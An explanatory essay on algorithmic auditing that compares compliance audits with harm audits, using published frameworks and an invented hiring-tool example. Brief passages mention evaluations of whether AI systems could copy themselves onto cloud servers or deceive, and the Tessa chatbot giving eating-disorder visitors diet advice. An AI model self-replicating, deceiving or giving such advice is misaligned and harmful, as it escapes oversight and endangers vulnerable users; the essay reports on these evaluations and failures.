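# Auditing Algorithms for Compliance and Auditing Them for Harm

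## What an algorithmic audit is and the two questions it can ask

An algorithmic audit is an evaluation of an algorithmic system, or of the organisation behind it, by someone at least partly independent of the people who built it. Its purpose is to hold someone accountable for what the system does. The systems range from simple statistical scores that rank job applicants to social media recommenders and large language models. Auditors include company staff, hired firms, regulators, academics and journalists. They ask two different questions: whether the system complies with a written rule, and whether it harms people.

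An audit for compliance and an audit for harm can reach different conclusions about the same system. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) distinguish auditing for reliability from auditing for societal harm, a distinction they take from a work of environmental studies, Lynch and Veland's *Urgency in the Anthropocene* (2018). Their example is a power plant, which can be "consistently productive" while its pollution damages the environment. An engineer who inspects the plant for outages will pass it. If the plant also keeps within its emissions permit, the permit inspector will pass it too, but people downwind may still fall ill because the permit omits a pollutant or sets a limit too high.

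The facial recognition company Clearview AI comes close to being such a plant. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) recount in *Outsider Oversight* that the company claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Clearview had also scraped billions of photographs from social media without asking the people in them, which no accuracy test could have revealed. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, considers it unclear whether the company broke the law, but has no doubt that it violated what customers and citizens expected of it.

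Raji and colleagues (2020) change the power plant example somewhat when they apply it to AI. In their version, ordinary engineering checks miss a system's failure to meet "declared ethical expectations", so they propose an internal audit against the company's own declared principles. This adds a better rule, but the auditor is still checking a rule and will mainly find the harms listed in the principles. The distinction between reliability and harm therefore differs slightly from the distinction between conformity and harm. A conformity audit, which many authors call a compliance audit, checks whether a system or organisation meets a requirement fixed in advance, which may well be an ethical one. A harm audit examines who gets hurt and how badly, whether or not a rule forbids it.

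### Two traditions behind one word

Most people know the word "audit" from accounting. Mökander dates modern auditing to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements. An accountant checks the books against set rules and gives an opinion, known as assurance, which investors rely on because they cannot see the books themselves. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards, defines a software audit similarly, as an independent check of whether software and the process used to produce it conform to applicable regulations, standards, plans or procedures. Raji and colleagues (2020) quote this definition and likewise say that audits often serve to check whether a process complies with company policy, industry standards or regulations. Even safety audits, which are meant to keep major accidents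 rare, compare what a firm does with its own policies and the law.

The other tradition comes from research on discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document the state of race relations. No statute yet protected civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion and needed figures to support their case. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests in which real people went looking for homes, and these exposed widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers. Later researchers used written applications instead. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four invented résumés each, some under white-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones.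 Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Researchers can copy this design closely to test an algorithm, by writing programs that pose as users, vary one trait at a time and record what the platform returns.

Audits in the social science tradition have tested for both harm and conformity. The civic groups of the 1940s recorded an injury that no civil rights statute yet prohibited, so their studies were harm audits in the strict sense. Once such statutes existed, the same kind of test helped enforce them, and a finding of unequal treatment became evidence of a breach.

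Vecchione and colleagues complained that, by 2021, people were calling almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. The word is still that broad. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses it both for testing how discriminatory, deceptive or sycophantic an AI system is and for checking compliance with AI regulations. The paper also lists the lack of a clear standard for an effective audit among the field's known problems.

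### The benchmark and who sets it

The benchmark is the stated requirement against which an auditor judges a system. (AI developers use the word differently, for a standard test set.) Mökander makes a predefined baseline part of the definition of an audit, and Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) likewise refer to "predefined standards, regulations, or ethical guidelines" in *Can AI be Auditable?*. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) set a looser condition in *AI auditing*, where an audit is any independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as the aim. The expectation can be as loose as a published AI principle or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate.

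On that looser definition, a harm audit also has a benchmark, because somebody must say what counts as harm before anyone can measure it. A conformity auditor starts with the standard, but a harm auditor can settle the benchmark later, after hearing who is complaining and about what. For this reason, Birhane and colleagues place a stage of "harms discovery" before the choice of standards.

A company, a standards body, a legislature or a regulator can set the benchmark for an audit. Companies usually write theirs as a list of AI principles. Raji and colleagues (2020) cite a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives that had issued such statements, and acknowledge the criticism that the statements are vague. At standards bodies such as the IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization, experts, typically from industry and academia, agree on technical norms. These norms are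 usually voluntary, but *Auditing algorithms* (2022), published by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, notes that a regulator can designate a standard, and that a firm that meets it is then presumed to comply with the regulation. A legislature or regulator can also write the requirement directly, as New York City did in 2021 when it barred employers from using automated hiring tools that had not had a recent bias audit.

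Finally, the auditor can decide what to test for, alone or with the people the system affects. In *Gender Shades*, the model case in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face classifiers and themselves chose to compare errors by gender and skin type. Birhane and colleagues cite other researchers who held workshops on child welfare algorithms with front-line staff and affected families.

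An audit's result can depend heavily on whose benchmark the auditor uses. The ACLU reported that Amazon's face recognition product had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used 80%, the product's default setting. The test was unfair by the standard of Amazon's recommendation, but it was a reasonable guess at how a police department would use the product with its default settings. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing under actual conditions of use.

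The regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum also warn that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can give advice but not assurance. This weakens a campaigner's claim that a system is safe by a benchmark the campaigner chose, and equally a company's claim that it passed its own audit against principles it wrote. It does not weaken a finding of harm, which depends more on good evidence than on an agreed standard.

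### First, second and third parties

Who does the audit is a separate matter from who sets the benchmark. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do directly relevant work. It uses the terms first-, second- and third-party auditors, a classification that the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, commends for separating the entities and incentives involved. The simplest version, used in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024), depends on the auditor's contract with the company. In a first-party audit the company examines itself, in a second-party audit a contractor it hired does the work, and in a third-party audit an outsider with no contract does it.

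The contract determines what the auditor can see and what the public learns. First-party auditors have the best access but rarely publish. Second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, Costanza-Chock said in an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* Third-party auditors publish their findings but have the least access. Hartmann and colleagues add that hired auditors may cater to their clients, which can lead to audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to give a system undeserved credibility.

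Poor access hampers some tests more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how well a simulated auditor could estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. But when the task was to catch a developer who reported false responses, access to the internals was decisive. An outside auditor is therefore better placed to detect discrimination than to catch a dishonest developer, at least with models this small.

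Authors define these labels differently, which can easily confuse someone reading several papers. Raji and colleagues (2022) follow an older convention, under which a second-party auditor acts for a contractual counterparty, such as a public body buying software, and a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. Their example of a third-party audit is one in which Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the company's effects on human rights in Myanmar. If audits are classified by contract, that was a second-party audit. The older convention also doesn't count the work of journalists and academics as audits, although Raji and colleagues credit that work with some of the most striking discoveries in the field.

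Researchers also define "internal" and "external" auditors differently. For Birhane and colleagues, any auditor with a contract is internal, including the "independent auditors" whom large platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm BABL AI, count a paid auditor as external if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

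The question auditors ask tends to be related to whether they have a contract with the company. Birhane and colleagues observe that auditors under contract typically test for compliance and try to limit the company's liability, while those without one look for harm to the people they speak for. Regulators are an exception, since they usually check for compliance but have no contract with the firms they inspect.

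### Audits and impact assessments

A harm audit that describes damage without passing or failing anyone begins to resemble an impact assessment. For Lam and colleagues, an audit must end in a determined outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that others can act on it, while an impact assessment has an open-ended result, such as a ranked list of risks with reasons for the ranking. Raji and colleagues (2022) also find impact assessments broader, because they can consider the trade-offs of releasing a product at all, whereas an audit compares the product's behaviour with clear expectations.

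In 2018, Stanford researchers evaluated a tool that scores calls to the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to help staff decide which ones to investigate. They compared outcomes before and after the tool was introduced. Decisions to investigate had become moderately more accurate and decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate, with no large or consistent differences by race or age. The evaluation did not give the tool a pass or fail, but the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that critics still worried it had lent the practice legitimacy and encouraged its spread.

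The boundary is also unclear from the other side. Canada's federal government requires an "algorithmic impact assessment" of its automated decision systems. The assessment is an online questionnaire that produces a risk level, which carries further obligations. This is much closer to a determined outcome than to an open-ended study.

### Where published classifications put the line

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote its report with the charity DataKind UK to clarify these terms for policymakers. The report divides the field into four approaches, two kinds of audit and two kinds of impact assessment.

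| Approach | What the assessor does | Usual assessor | When | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Tests a system for a particular bias | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | After deployment | Social science audit studies |
| Regulatory inspection | Checks a whole system against regulation or norms | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | After deployment, sometimes continuously | Financial and other regulatory audits |
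| Risk assessment | Looks ahead to possible effects on society | Those who create or commission the system | Before deployment, sometimes continuously | Environmental and data protection assessments |
| Impact evaluation | Studies effects on users or a population | Researchers, policymakers | After deployment | Policy impact assessments |

Only one row of the table, regulatory inspection, concerns conformity, while the other three concern harm. The term "audit" therefore covers both purposes. The bias audit is the narrowest of the harm approaches because it needs a specific hypothesis to test. A system that treats men and women alike may still discriminate in some way that nobody tested.

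Mökander instead sorts audits by their benchmark: technical specifications for technical audits, regulations for legal audits, and voluntary principles for ethics-based audits. All three are in a sense conformity audits, because each has a predefined baseline. Harm appears within the ethics-based category, where auditors who collaborate with the company aim to provide assurance and adversarial auditors, who work without access to the source code, aim to expose harms. Hartmann and colleagues divide audits more bluntly, by who conducts them. In their account, conformity assessments aim at compliance, while third-party audits by researchers and civil society aim to prevent or uncover harm.

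Mökander also distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which test what a system outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how a provider trains its staff, assembles its data and tests its products. Either kind can check for conformity or for harm. An output test can check a legal threshold or reveal an injury that no law covers, and a review of procedures can trace a known injury to the training data that caused it. But a process-oriented audit that reviews only paperwork can end in a pass without anyone having examined what the system does to people, so Mökander wants auditors to combine the two.

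## How each test is specified, with one hiring tool tested four ways

Suppose an employer runs a scoring tool on 1,000 male and 1,000 female job applicants, and the tool selects 300 of the men and 250 of the women for interview. (All figures for this tool are invented.) The selection rate is 30% for men and 25% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so the women's impact ratio is 25% divided by 30%, or 0.83.

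Whether 0.83 is a good result depends on the benchmark, and an auditor looking for harm may need quite different figures.

### The steps of a conformity audit

Lam and colleagues call their version of the conformity audit a "criterion audit". An independent auditor takes a normative framework, such as a law or a voluntary standard, and derives verifiable or observable criteria from it. The system complies only if it meets all of them. Each criterion must be precise enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit.

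The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and how the company uses it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion. The auditor forms a first opinion and asks for more evidence where the documents fall short.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading message logs or by watching staff repeat a calculation.
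4. The auditor publishes a report giving the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

These steps assume what Lam and colleagues call indirect verification, in which the company tests its own system and the auditor checks the work. In a direct assessment, the auditor does the testing. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification, partly because it is cheaper for a company with hundreds of algorithms and partly because auditors may be poor judges of tests they ran themselves. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

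Another reason to test a tool directly is that the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Documents about how a company built its tool therefore can't establish how the tool behaves. To establish that, an auditor needs at least to be able to give the tool inputs and see the outputs. But these queries reveal nothing about the developer's intentions or working practices.

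Lam and colleagues tried out their method by writing 14 criteria for New York City's hiring law. Eight concern the statistics, which are all the law explicitly requires. Of the other six, three concern who in the company is accountable for bias, and three concern the company's own risk assessment. Lam and colleagues added these six because they doubt that a company with nobody in charge of bias can produce a trustworthy ratio.

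The detailed criteria still leave much to the auditor's judgement. An impact ratio below 0.8 doesn't fail the audit, but the company must justify the group's disadvantage, and the auditor must assess the justification. The company must also justify its choice of dataset, its default settings, the exclusion of any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, and its definition of a positive outcome. That definition can change the result a great deal. If the employer in the invented example goes on to hire 60 men and 40 women, the impact ratio is 0.83 at the interview stage but 0.67 at the hiring stage. The interviewers may have caused some of the extra gap, so the auditor has to decide whether it belongs in an audit of the tool.

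### What makes a criterion suitable

Accountants have a general test for whether a criterion is fit to use, set out in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). This is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. It defines criteria as benchmarks for measuring or evaluating a subject. Before accepting an assurance job, the auditor must check that the criteria have five characteristics. The right-hand column below applies them to the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold for the impact ratio at 0.8.

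| Characteristic | What it requires | The four-fifths rule, applied to the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the report's intended users make decisions | Helps an employer gauge its legal risk, but tells an applicant little about her own chances |
| Completeness | The result omits nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Omits errors about qualified people, and anyone who never finished the test |
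| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Strong, once everyone agrees what counts as selection |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Depends on who picks the data and the hiring stage |
| Understandability | Intended users can understand the result | Strong, though readers may mistake a ratio above 0.8 for a finding of no discrimination |

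Relevance and completeness both depend on who the intended users are. The IAASB defines them as the people the auditor expects to use the report, which for a hiring tool usually means employers and perhaps a regulator. Criteria can be complete for an employer deciding whether to buy the tool but still omit something that matters very much to applicants. The IAASB considers an audit more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria, but rejected applicants benefit from this only if they count as intended users.

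The standard also presumes that criteria set by law are suitable, unless something indicates otherwise. It presumes the same of criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, if the criteria are relevant to users' needs. A company can write its own criteria, but they aren't suitable if the resulting report would mislead its intended users.

The IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations or judgments of an individual's experiences" as criteria, which matters particularly for harm. An auditor therefore can't give assurance that a hiring tool "treats disabled applicants with respect", or use one applicant's account of a humiliating interview as the benchmark. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the auditor can give assurance on that aspect, but may need to make clear that the report doesn't cover the rest. For the hiring tool, the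 auditor could give an opinion on the impact ratio and warn that the audit didn't examine how disabled applicants fared.

Readers should also check whether an auditor is giving "reasonable assurance" or "limited assurance". For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state an opinion on whether the information meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error, so finding nothing wrong is much weaker evidence that the tool conforms.

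### The steps of a harm audit

Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who runs an auditing consultancy, starts by asking whom an algorithm fails. In *Auditing as policy*, a note to the OECD, O'Neil (2023) suggests that regulators first list possible problems, each stated as a certain group having a worse result on a certain outcome. They then turn each item into a measurement and decide who reports it, how often, and what happens if the result is bad. The note compares this to designing an aircraft cockpit, in which each dial monitors one danger.

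Her firm makes the list with a grid called the Ethical Matrix, adapted from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, the firm's article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains how it works. Each row is a group of stakeholders, meaning people who build, use or are affected by the system. A subgroup with distinct concerns gets its own row. The auditors ask representatives of each group how the system could fail or succeed for them, and the answers become the columns. Each cell describes how one concern applies to one group.

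The auditors next judge how serious each cell is. They consider how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly, using existing data where they can. A cell is red if someone could suffer grave harm or if the system violates a hard constraint such as a law. It is yellow if it raises some ethical worry, and green if it raises none. For a tool that flags suspicious payments, a false alarm freezes an honest customer's account, which is serious for the customer and moderately serious for the company. A missed fraud harms the company, but honest customers are indifferent to it.

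Here is how a matrix for the invented hiring tool might look before anyone has collected data:

| Stakeholder | Rejecting a qualified person | Shutting someone out with a timed video test |
|---|---|---|
| Men applying | Yellow: a lost interview | Green: few men affected |
| Women applying | Red: a lost interview, perhaps more often than for men | Green: few women affected |
| Disabled applicants | Yellow: a lost interview, frequency unknown | Red: no chance to compete at all |
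| Employer | Yellow: loses good staff | Yellow: loses good staff and risks a lawsuit |

An auditor who thinks that losing one interview is rarely a grave harm could reasonably colour the women's first cell yellow. The method has no formula for weighing a small harm to many people against a large harm to a few. A cell can be red because the tool breaks a legal limit, and checking that is a conformity test, but "gravely harmed" has no numerical threshold. O'Neil, in *Algorithmic Stakeholders*, a short introduction to the matrix, admits that the discussion of each cell is subjective and would probably go differently with different stakeholders. She presents the matrix as a way to make sure that nobody has ignored an obvious problem, which is a more modest aim than measuring total harm.

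Choosing a measure also takes judgement. The OECD note describes a tool that gives each candidate a fit score from 1 to 100 and uses the scores to sort candidates into low, medium and high tiers, from which managers choose whom to interview. An auditor worried about gender could compare average scores, the share of women and men in each tier, or the share invited to interview. These measures can give different results. For example, if women and men have the same average score but men's scores vary more, men may dominate both the top and the bottom tier.

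The auditor must also decide which differences between candidates are legitimate. The firm's article proposes comparing equally qualified people, and uses mortgages to show how contentious this can be. Lenders would consider a credit score a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, but the widely used FICO score favours homeowners. It has long counted mortgage payments, while rent payments began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. Decades of racist lending helped determine who owns a home, so an auditor who adjusts for credit scores will explain away part of the racial gap in refusals. An auditor who doesn't adjust for them will count some ordinary credit risk as discrimination, and statistics can't determine which choice is right.

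A harm audit can become a conformity audit once somebody writes these choices down. Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination in insurance in 2021, and O'Neil's firm helped the state's insurance regulator implement it. Under a draft rule for life insurance, insurers would have to compare approval rates and prices across races, and could adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, the type of policy and the size of the death benefit. According to the notes in the original edition of *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, the firm's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, a statistically significant gap of more than five percentage points would trigger further tests. An auditor applying that rule would no longer need to decide what counts as unfair, because the regulator had already defined it.

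O'Neil doubts that this can be done for all algorithms at once. The OECD note gives the example of a diabetes risk score, which helps a patient when a doctor has it but could keep a job applicant from being hired if an employer gets it. The note also says that ChatGPT and Facebook's news feed are too broad to audit comprehensively, and recommends taking one group and one harm at a time, such as teenagers and disordered eating. In Frazier and O'Neil's *Scaling Laws* (2026), a podcast interview, O'Neil again explains why auditing cannot be reduced to a checklist.

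### The matrix on a real hiring tool

In 2020 O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) used the matrix to audit HireVue, a company that scores job candidates from video interviews and online games. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one product, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The auditors interviewed HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations that represent neuro-atypical and minority candidates.

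The interviews raised several concerns that an impact ratio would have missed. Candidates with speech disorders might find the video recording disconcerting, and people less used to technology might struggle with the games. Some candidates might refuse to take the assessment or give up partway. HireVue's records suggested that certain groups were more likely to abandon it after starting, but could not show who had dropped out beforehand. Impact ratios often could not be computed for disability and religion because employers seldom collect the data.

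The system set aside roughly 5% of videos for a human reviewer because they contained too little speech to score. Another finding was that this rate differed by ethnicity, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers, then had the algorithm score them too, which equalised the rate across ethnic groups. We can't tell from this whether the candidates with short answers got further than they would have if a human had reviewed them.

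ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and its report lists what HireVue had done or planned to do about each concern. The auditors accepted HireVue's account of the state of these fixes without checking it. They also say that clear legal standards such as the four-fifths rule are "easier to audit" than the rest of fairness work. The case is good evidence that asking people about harms produces a longer and more specific list than a statistical test would, but much weaker evidence that the audit left candidates better off.

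O'Neil's firm makes a stronger claim about Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline in May 2023 after it gave some visitors diet advice, including a recommendation to keep to a "safe daily calorie deficit". In an article, the firm sketches a matrix with a separate row for visitors with eating disorders, since bad advice could cause them a relapse, and says that such an audit could have prevented the failure. This is plausible, but it is easy to choose the right row after the event, and the firm sells these audits. Elsewhere in the article, the firm acknowledges that adversarial testing can't cover risks nobody has imagined, and the matrix has the same limitation because it has no row for a group nobody thought of.

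### Four tests of the invented tool

Returning to the 300 men and 250 women, here are four tests that an auditor could apply to the same tool:

| Test | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A law that requires only publication | A recent audit, with a summary online | Satisfied, whatever the ratio |
| The four-fifths rule | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | Met, at 0.83 |
| The company's own policy | Impact ratio of at least 0.9 | Breached, at 0.83 |
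| A harm audit | No fixed threshold | 35% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women wrongly rejected |

The publication law only requires the employer to commission an audit and post the summary, so a ratio of 0.3 would comply equally well. New York's law works this way, as Lam and colleagues note. With 300 men selected, the four-fifths rule requires the tool to select at least 240 women. It selects 250, which satisfies the rule but is 20 short of the 270 that the company's policy calls for.

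Cen and Alur express this kind of requirement as a function *g* that is zero or negative when the system complies. For the four-fifths rule, *g* can be 0.8 minus the impact ratio, which is −0.03 for this tool. For the company's policy, it is 0.9 minus the impact ratio, which is about +0.07, so the tool breaches the policy. No such function exists for the publication law, because compliance with that law doesn't depend on how the tool behaves.

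So far the calculation covers only the 2,000 applicants. If we treat them as a sample of everyone the tool will score, a standard 95% interval for its long-run impact ratio runs from about 0.72 to 0.96. Cen and Alur recommend treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the system complies, or presumes that it doesn't, and gives up the presumption only if the evidence against it is strong. Because this interval includes 0.8, an auditor who presumes that the tool meets the four-fifths rule will pass it, while one who presumes the opposite will fail it on the same figures. The choice also affects what companies disclose, because a company gains little by handing over more data if auditors presume compliance, but has a reason to supply as much helpful evidence as it can if they presume a breach.

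A gap this large between men and women would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so it is statistically significant even though the ratio is above 0.8. Under HireVue's internal rule, the company won't release an assessment if the gap is both statistically significant and large in practical terms. If it finds only partial evidence, it advises clients not to use the assessment to disqualify candidates. The invented tool seems to fall into this second group, so HireVue's rule is stricter here than the four-fifths rule alone.

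The four-fifths rule may soon lose some of its official standing. It comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), whose Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures define adverse impact. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action to rescind the interpretive parts of those guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree notes that the agenda only states the agency's intentions and doesn't change existing law. Rescission would remove a familiar benchmark for conformity auditors without changing the tool's effect on the women it rejects.

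The harm auditor wants to know how often the tool rejects people who could do the job. Suppose 400 of the men and 400 of the women are qualified, and the tool selects 260 of those men and 200 of those women. It then rejects 140 qualified men (35%) and 200 qualified women (50%).

The overall impact ratio understates this difference because it counts qualified and unqualified selections equally, and the tool selects 50 unqualified women and 40 unqualified men. Among qualified applicants, the tool selects 65% of men and 50% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.77. An auditor who applied the four-fifths threshold only to qualified applicants would fail the tool.

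With 550 interview places for 800 qualified people, even a perfect tool would reject 250 of them, or 31%. The rate for men is close to this minimum, while the rate for women is far above it. I expect most harm auditors would call that a serious problem, but no rule defines what counts as serious.

The figures also depend on how the employer defines "qualified". Suppose the employer uses past performance ratings, and managers have tended to underrate women. Fewer than 400 women will then count as qualified, and some of the tool's wrongful rejections will look correct. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) developed an audit matrix for hiring tools that is meant to expose such assumptions.

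None of these four results would show whether the video test's time limit excludes disabled people. Suppose that 60 disabled people began the test, ran out of time and gave up. They aren't among the 2,000 applicants, who all finished, so the impact ratio stays at 0.83 and the rates of wrongful rejection stay at 35% and 50%. Adding disability to the groups compared wouldn't reveal the problem either, because these people never received a score. An auditor could discover it by interviewing disabled applicants, counting abandoned sessions or checking whether the employer offers extra time. Only counting abandoned sessions yields a number, and that number would include people who gave up for other reasons.

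### Four combinations of conformity and harm

Conformity and harm can occur in any combination:

| | No serious harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Conforms | A tool with similar error rates for all groups and a current published audit | The invented tool, judged by the four-fifths rule |
| Does not conform | The first tool again, after the employer lets its audit expire | The invented tool, judged by the company's policy |

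The invented tool appears twice in the right-hand column. Its treatment of women and disabled applicants is the same in both cells, and only the benchmark differs. A company could therefore move its tool from "does not conform" to "conforms" by lowering its own target from 0.9 to 0.8, without improving how the tool treats applicants.

The bottom left cell is the least intuitive. An expired audit is a breach that hasn't yet hurt anyone, though it may matter later, because nobody will notice if the tool gets worse. A more contentious candidate for this cell is a tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants, 400 men and 280 women. It wrongly rejects nobody, yet its impact ratio is 0.70. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer can defend such a tool by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Whether the tool is harmless depends on whether the qualification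 is fair, the same difficulty that arose with credit scores.

### What a pass is worth

The table of combinations doesn't show how many systems fall into each cell, and a reader needs to know this to judge what a pass is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of systems are harmful, and that 60% of harmful systems and 95% of harmless ones pass a certain conformity audit. Out of 1,000 systems, the results would be:

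| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Of the 880 systems that pass, 120 are harmful, so a pass lowers the chance that a system is harmful only from 20% to about 14%. A failure is much more informative, since 80 of the 120 systems that fail are harmful, which raises the chance to 67%.

The value of a pass depends mostly on what share of harmful systems pass. If only 10% of them passed, the chance of harm after a pass would be under 3%. If they passed as often as harmless ones, the chance would remain at 20%, and a pass would be no evidence that a system is harmless. A law that requires only publication comes close to this second case, unless companies with bad results withdraw their tools rather than publish.

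A harmful system can pass because the auditor overlooks a breach or because the benchmark doesn't cover the harm. Suppose that 30 of the 120 harmful systems that passed had breached the benchmark without the auditor noticing, and that the other 90 met it. Better access and larger samples could catch the first 30, which would lower the chance of harm after a pass from 14% to about 11%. Applying the same benchmark more carefully wouldn't catch the other 90.

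Companies can also make a pass less informative by looking for a lenient auditor. Lam and colleagues warn that little prevents this practice, known in finance as opinion shopping, in AI auditing. Suppose each company can try up to three auditors, who judge independently and have the same pass rates as before, and publishes only a favourable result. About 94% of harmful systems would then eventually pass, along with nearly all harmless ones, and about 19% of the systems that passed would be harmful.

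## The arguments for each aim and what auditors say

If passing an audit means only as much as the benchmark used, someone has to justify fixing that benchmark before the audit starts. The alternative is to let the auditor, or the people a system affects, decide during the audit what to look for. There are good arguments for both approaches, though most of them prove less than their supporters want.

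### The case for a fixed benchmark

A fixed benchmark lets readers compare results and dispute them. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu give an example in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). In March 2022 Dutch government auditors reported that three of nine algorithms used by public agencies met the requirements of a published framework covering governance, data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Facebook's civil rights audit of 2020, which the company commissioned from a former ACLU official and a civil rights lawyer, had no such framework. The auditors criticized the company severely, but readers couldn't tell whether Facebook had done better or worse than its rivals, or what would have counted as failing.

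However, an employer can compare two vendors' impact ratios without a pass mark such as 0.8, as long as both vendors calculate them the same way. Goodman and Tréhu also warn that the standard can become a ceiling. If 0.8 is a pass, a vendor with a ratio of 0.81 has little reason to aim for 0.95. Even choosing the measure is difficult. Reid Blackman, who runs an ethics consultancy, said in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?* that no system can be fair by every metric at once, so somebody must judge which metric suits each use. The argument from comparison therefore strongly supports common methods and open publication, but gives weaker support to thresholds.

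Liability is another reason to set a fixed benchmark. Financial auditors can face legal action from regulators and third parties if they miss misstatements or knowingly help with fraud. Goodman and Tréhu doubt that similar liability could work for algorithmic auditors while they are unclear about the standards, because fear of being sued could make them too cautious to be useful. Courts can hold doctors liable for carelessness without a checklist for every operation because they judge carelessness largely by what competent members of the profession do. Algorithmic auditors have hardly any settled practice to be judged against, so the argument for a fixed benchmark holds. However, an auditor who is liable only for applying a standard properly isn't liable for harms the standard leaves out.

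Another argument for compliance audits appeals to democracy. A legislature answers to voters, while an auditor usually answers to a client or an employer, so the legislature has more right to decide how much inequality or danger is unacceptable. This seems correct, but it supports only audits against benchmarks that a legislature wrote or clearly delegated, not audits against a company's own policy. A harm auditor can also accept the argument and still report that a tool wrongly rejects more qualified women than qualified men, leaving lawmakers to decide whether that is tolerable.

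Finally, without a standard, auditors pick their own. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) shows how widely their choices can vary. METR, a non-profit, evaluated whether AI systems could copy themselves and survive on a cloud server. Apollo Research looked for deception, and Fiddler Auditor, a commercial product, tested for qualities such as robustness, fairness and privacy. A company could truthfully say it had been audited after any of these, so a reader would learn very little from that statement alone.

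Fixing the benchmark in advance doesn't make it independent, though. Under the detailed rules for audits of large platforms in the EU, the platform itself first writes the benchmarks. An auditor can say they need improvement, but Terzis and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the outcome, because the rules allow a conclusion of "positive with comments". They also worry that platforms will choose auditors whose benchmarks are easy to meet.

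*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a compromise for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. All auditors would follow a standardised process, but they could define their own metrics and criteria and change the scope when new problems emerged, rather than merely validate an approach the company had chosen. This would make audits somewhat harder to compare but auditors more independent, and readers could still judge the auditors' choices if the auditors published them.

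### Late rules, captured rules and wrong objectives

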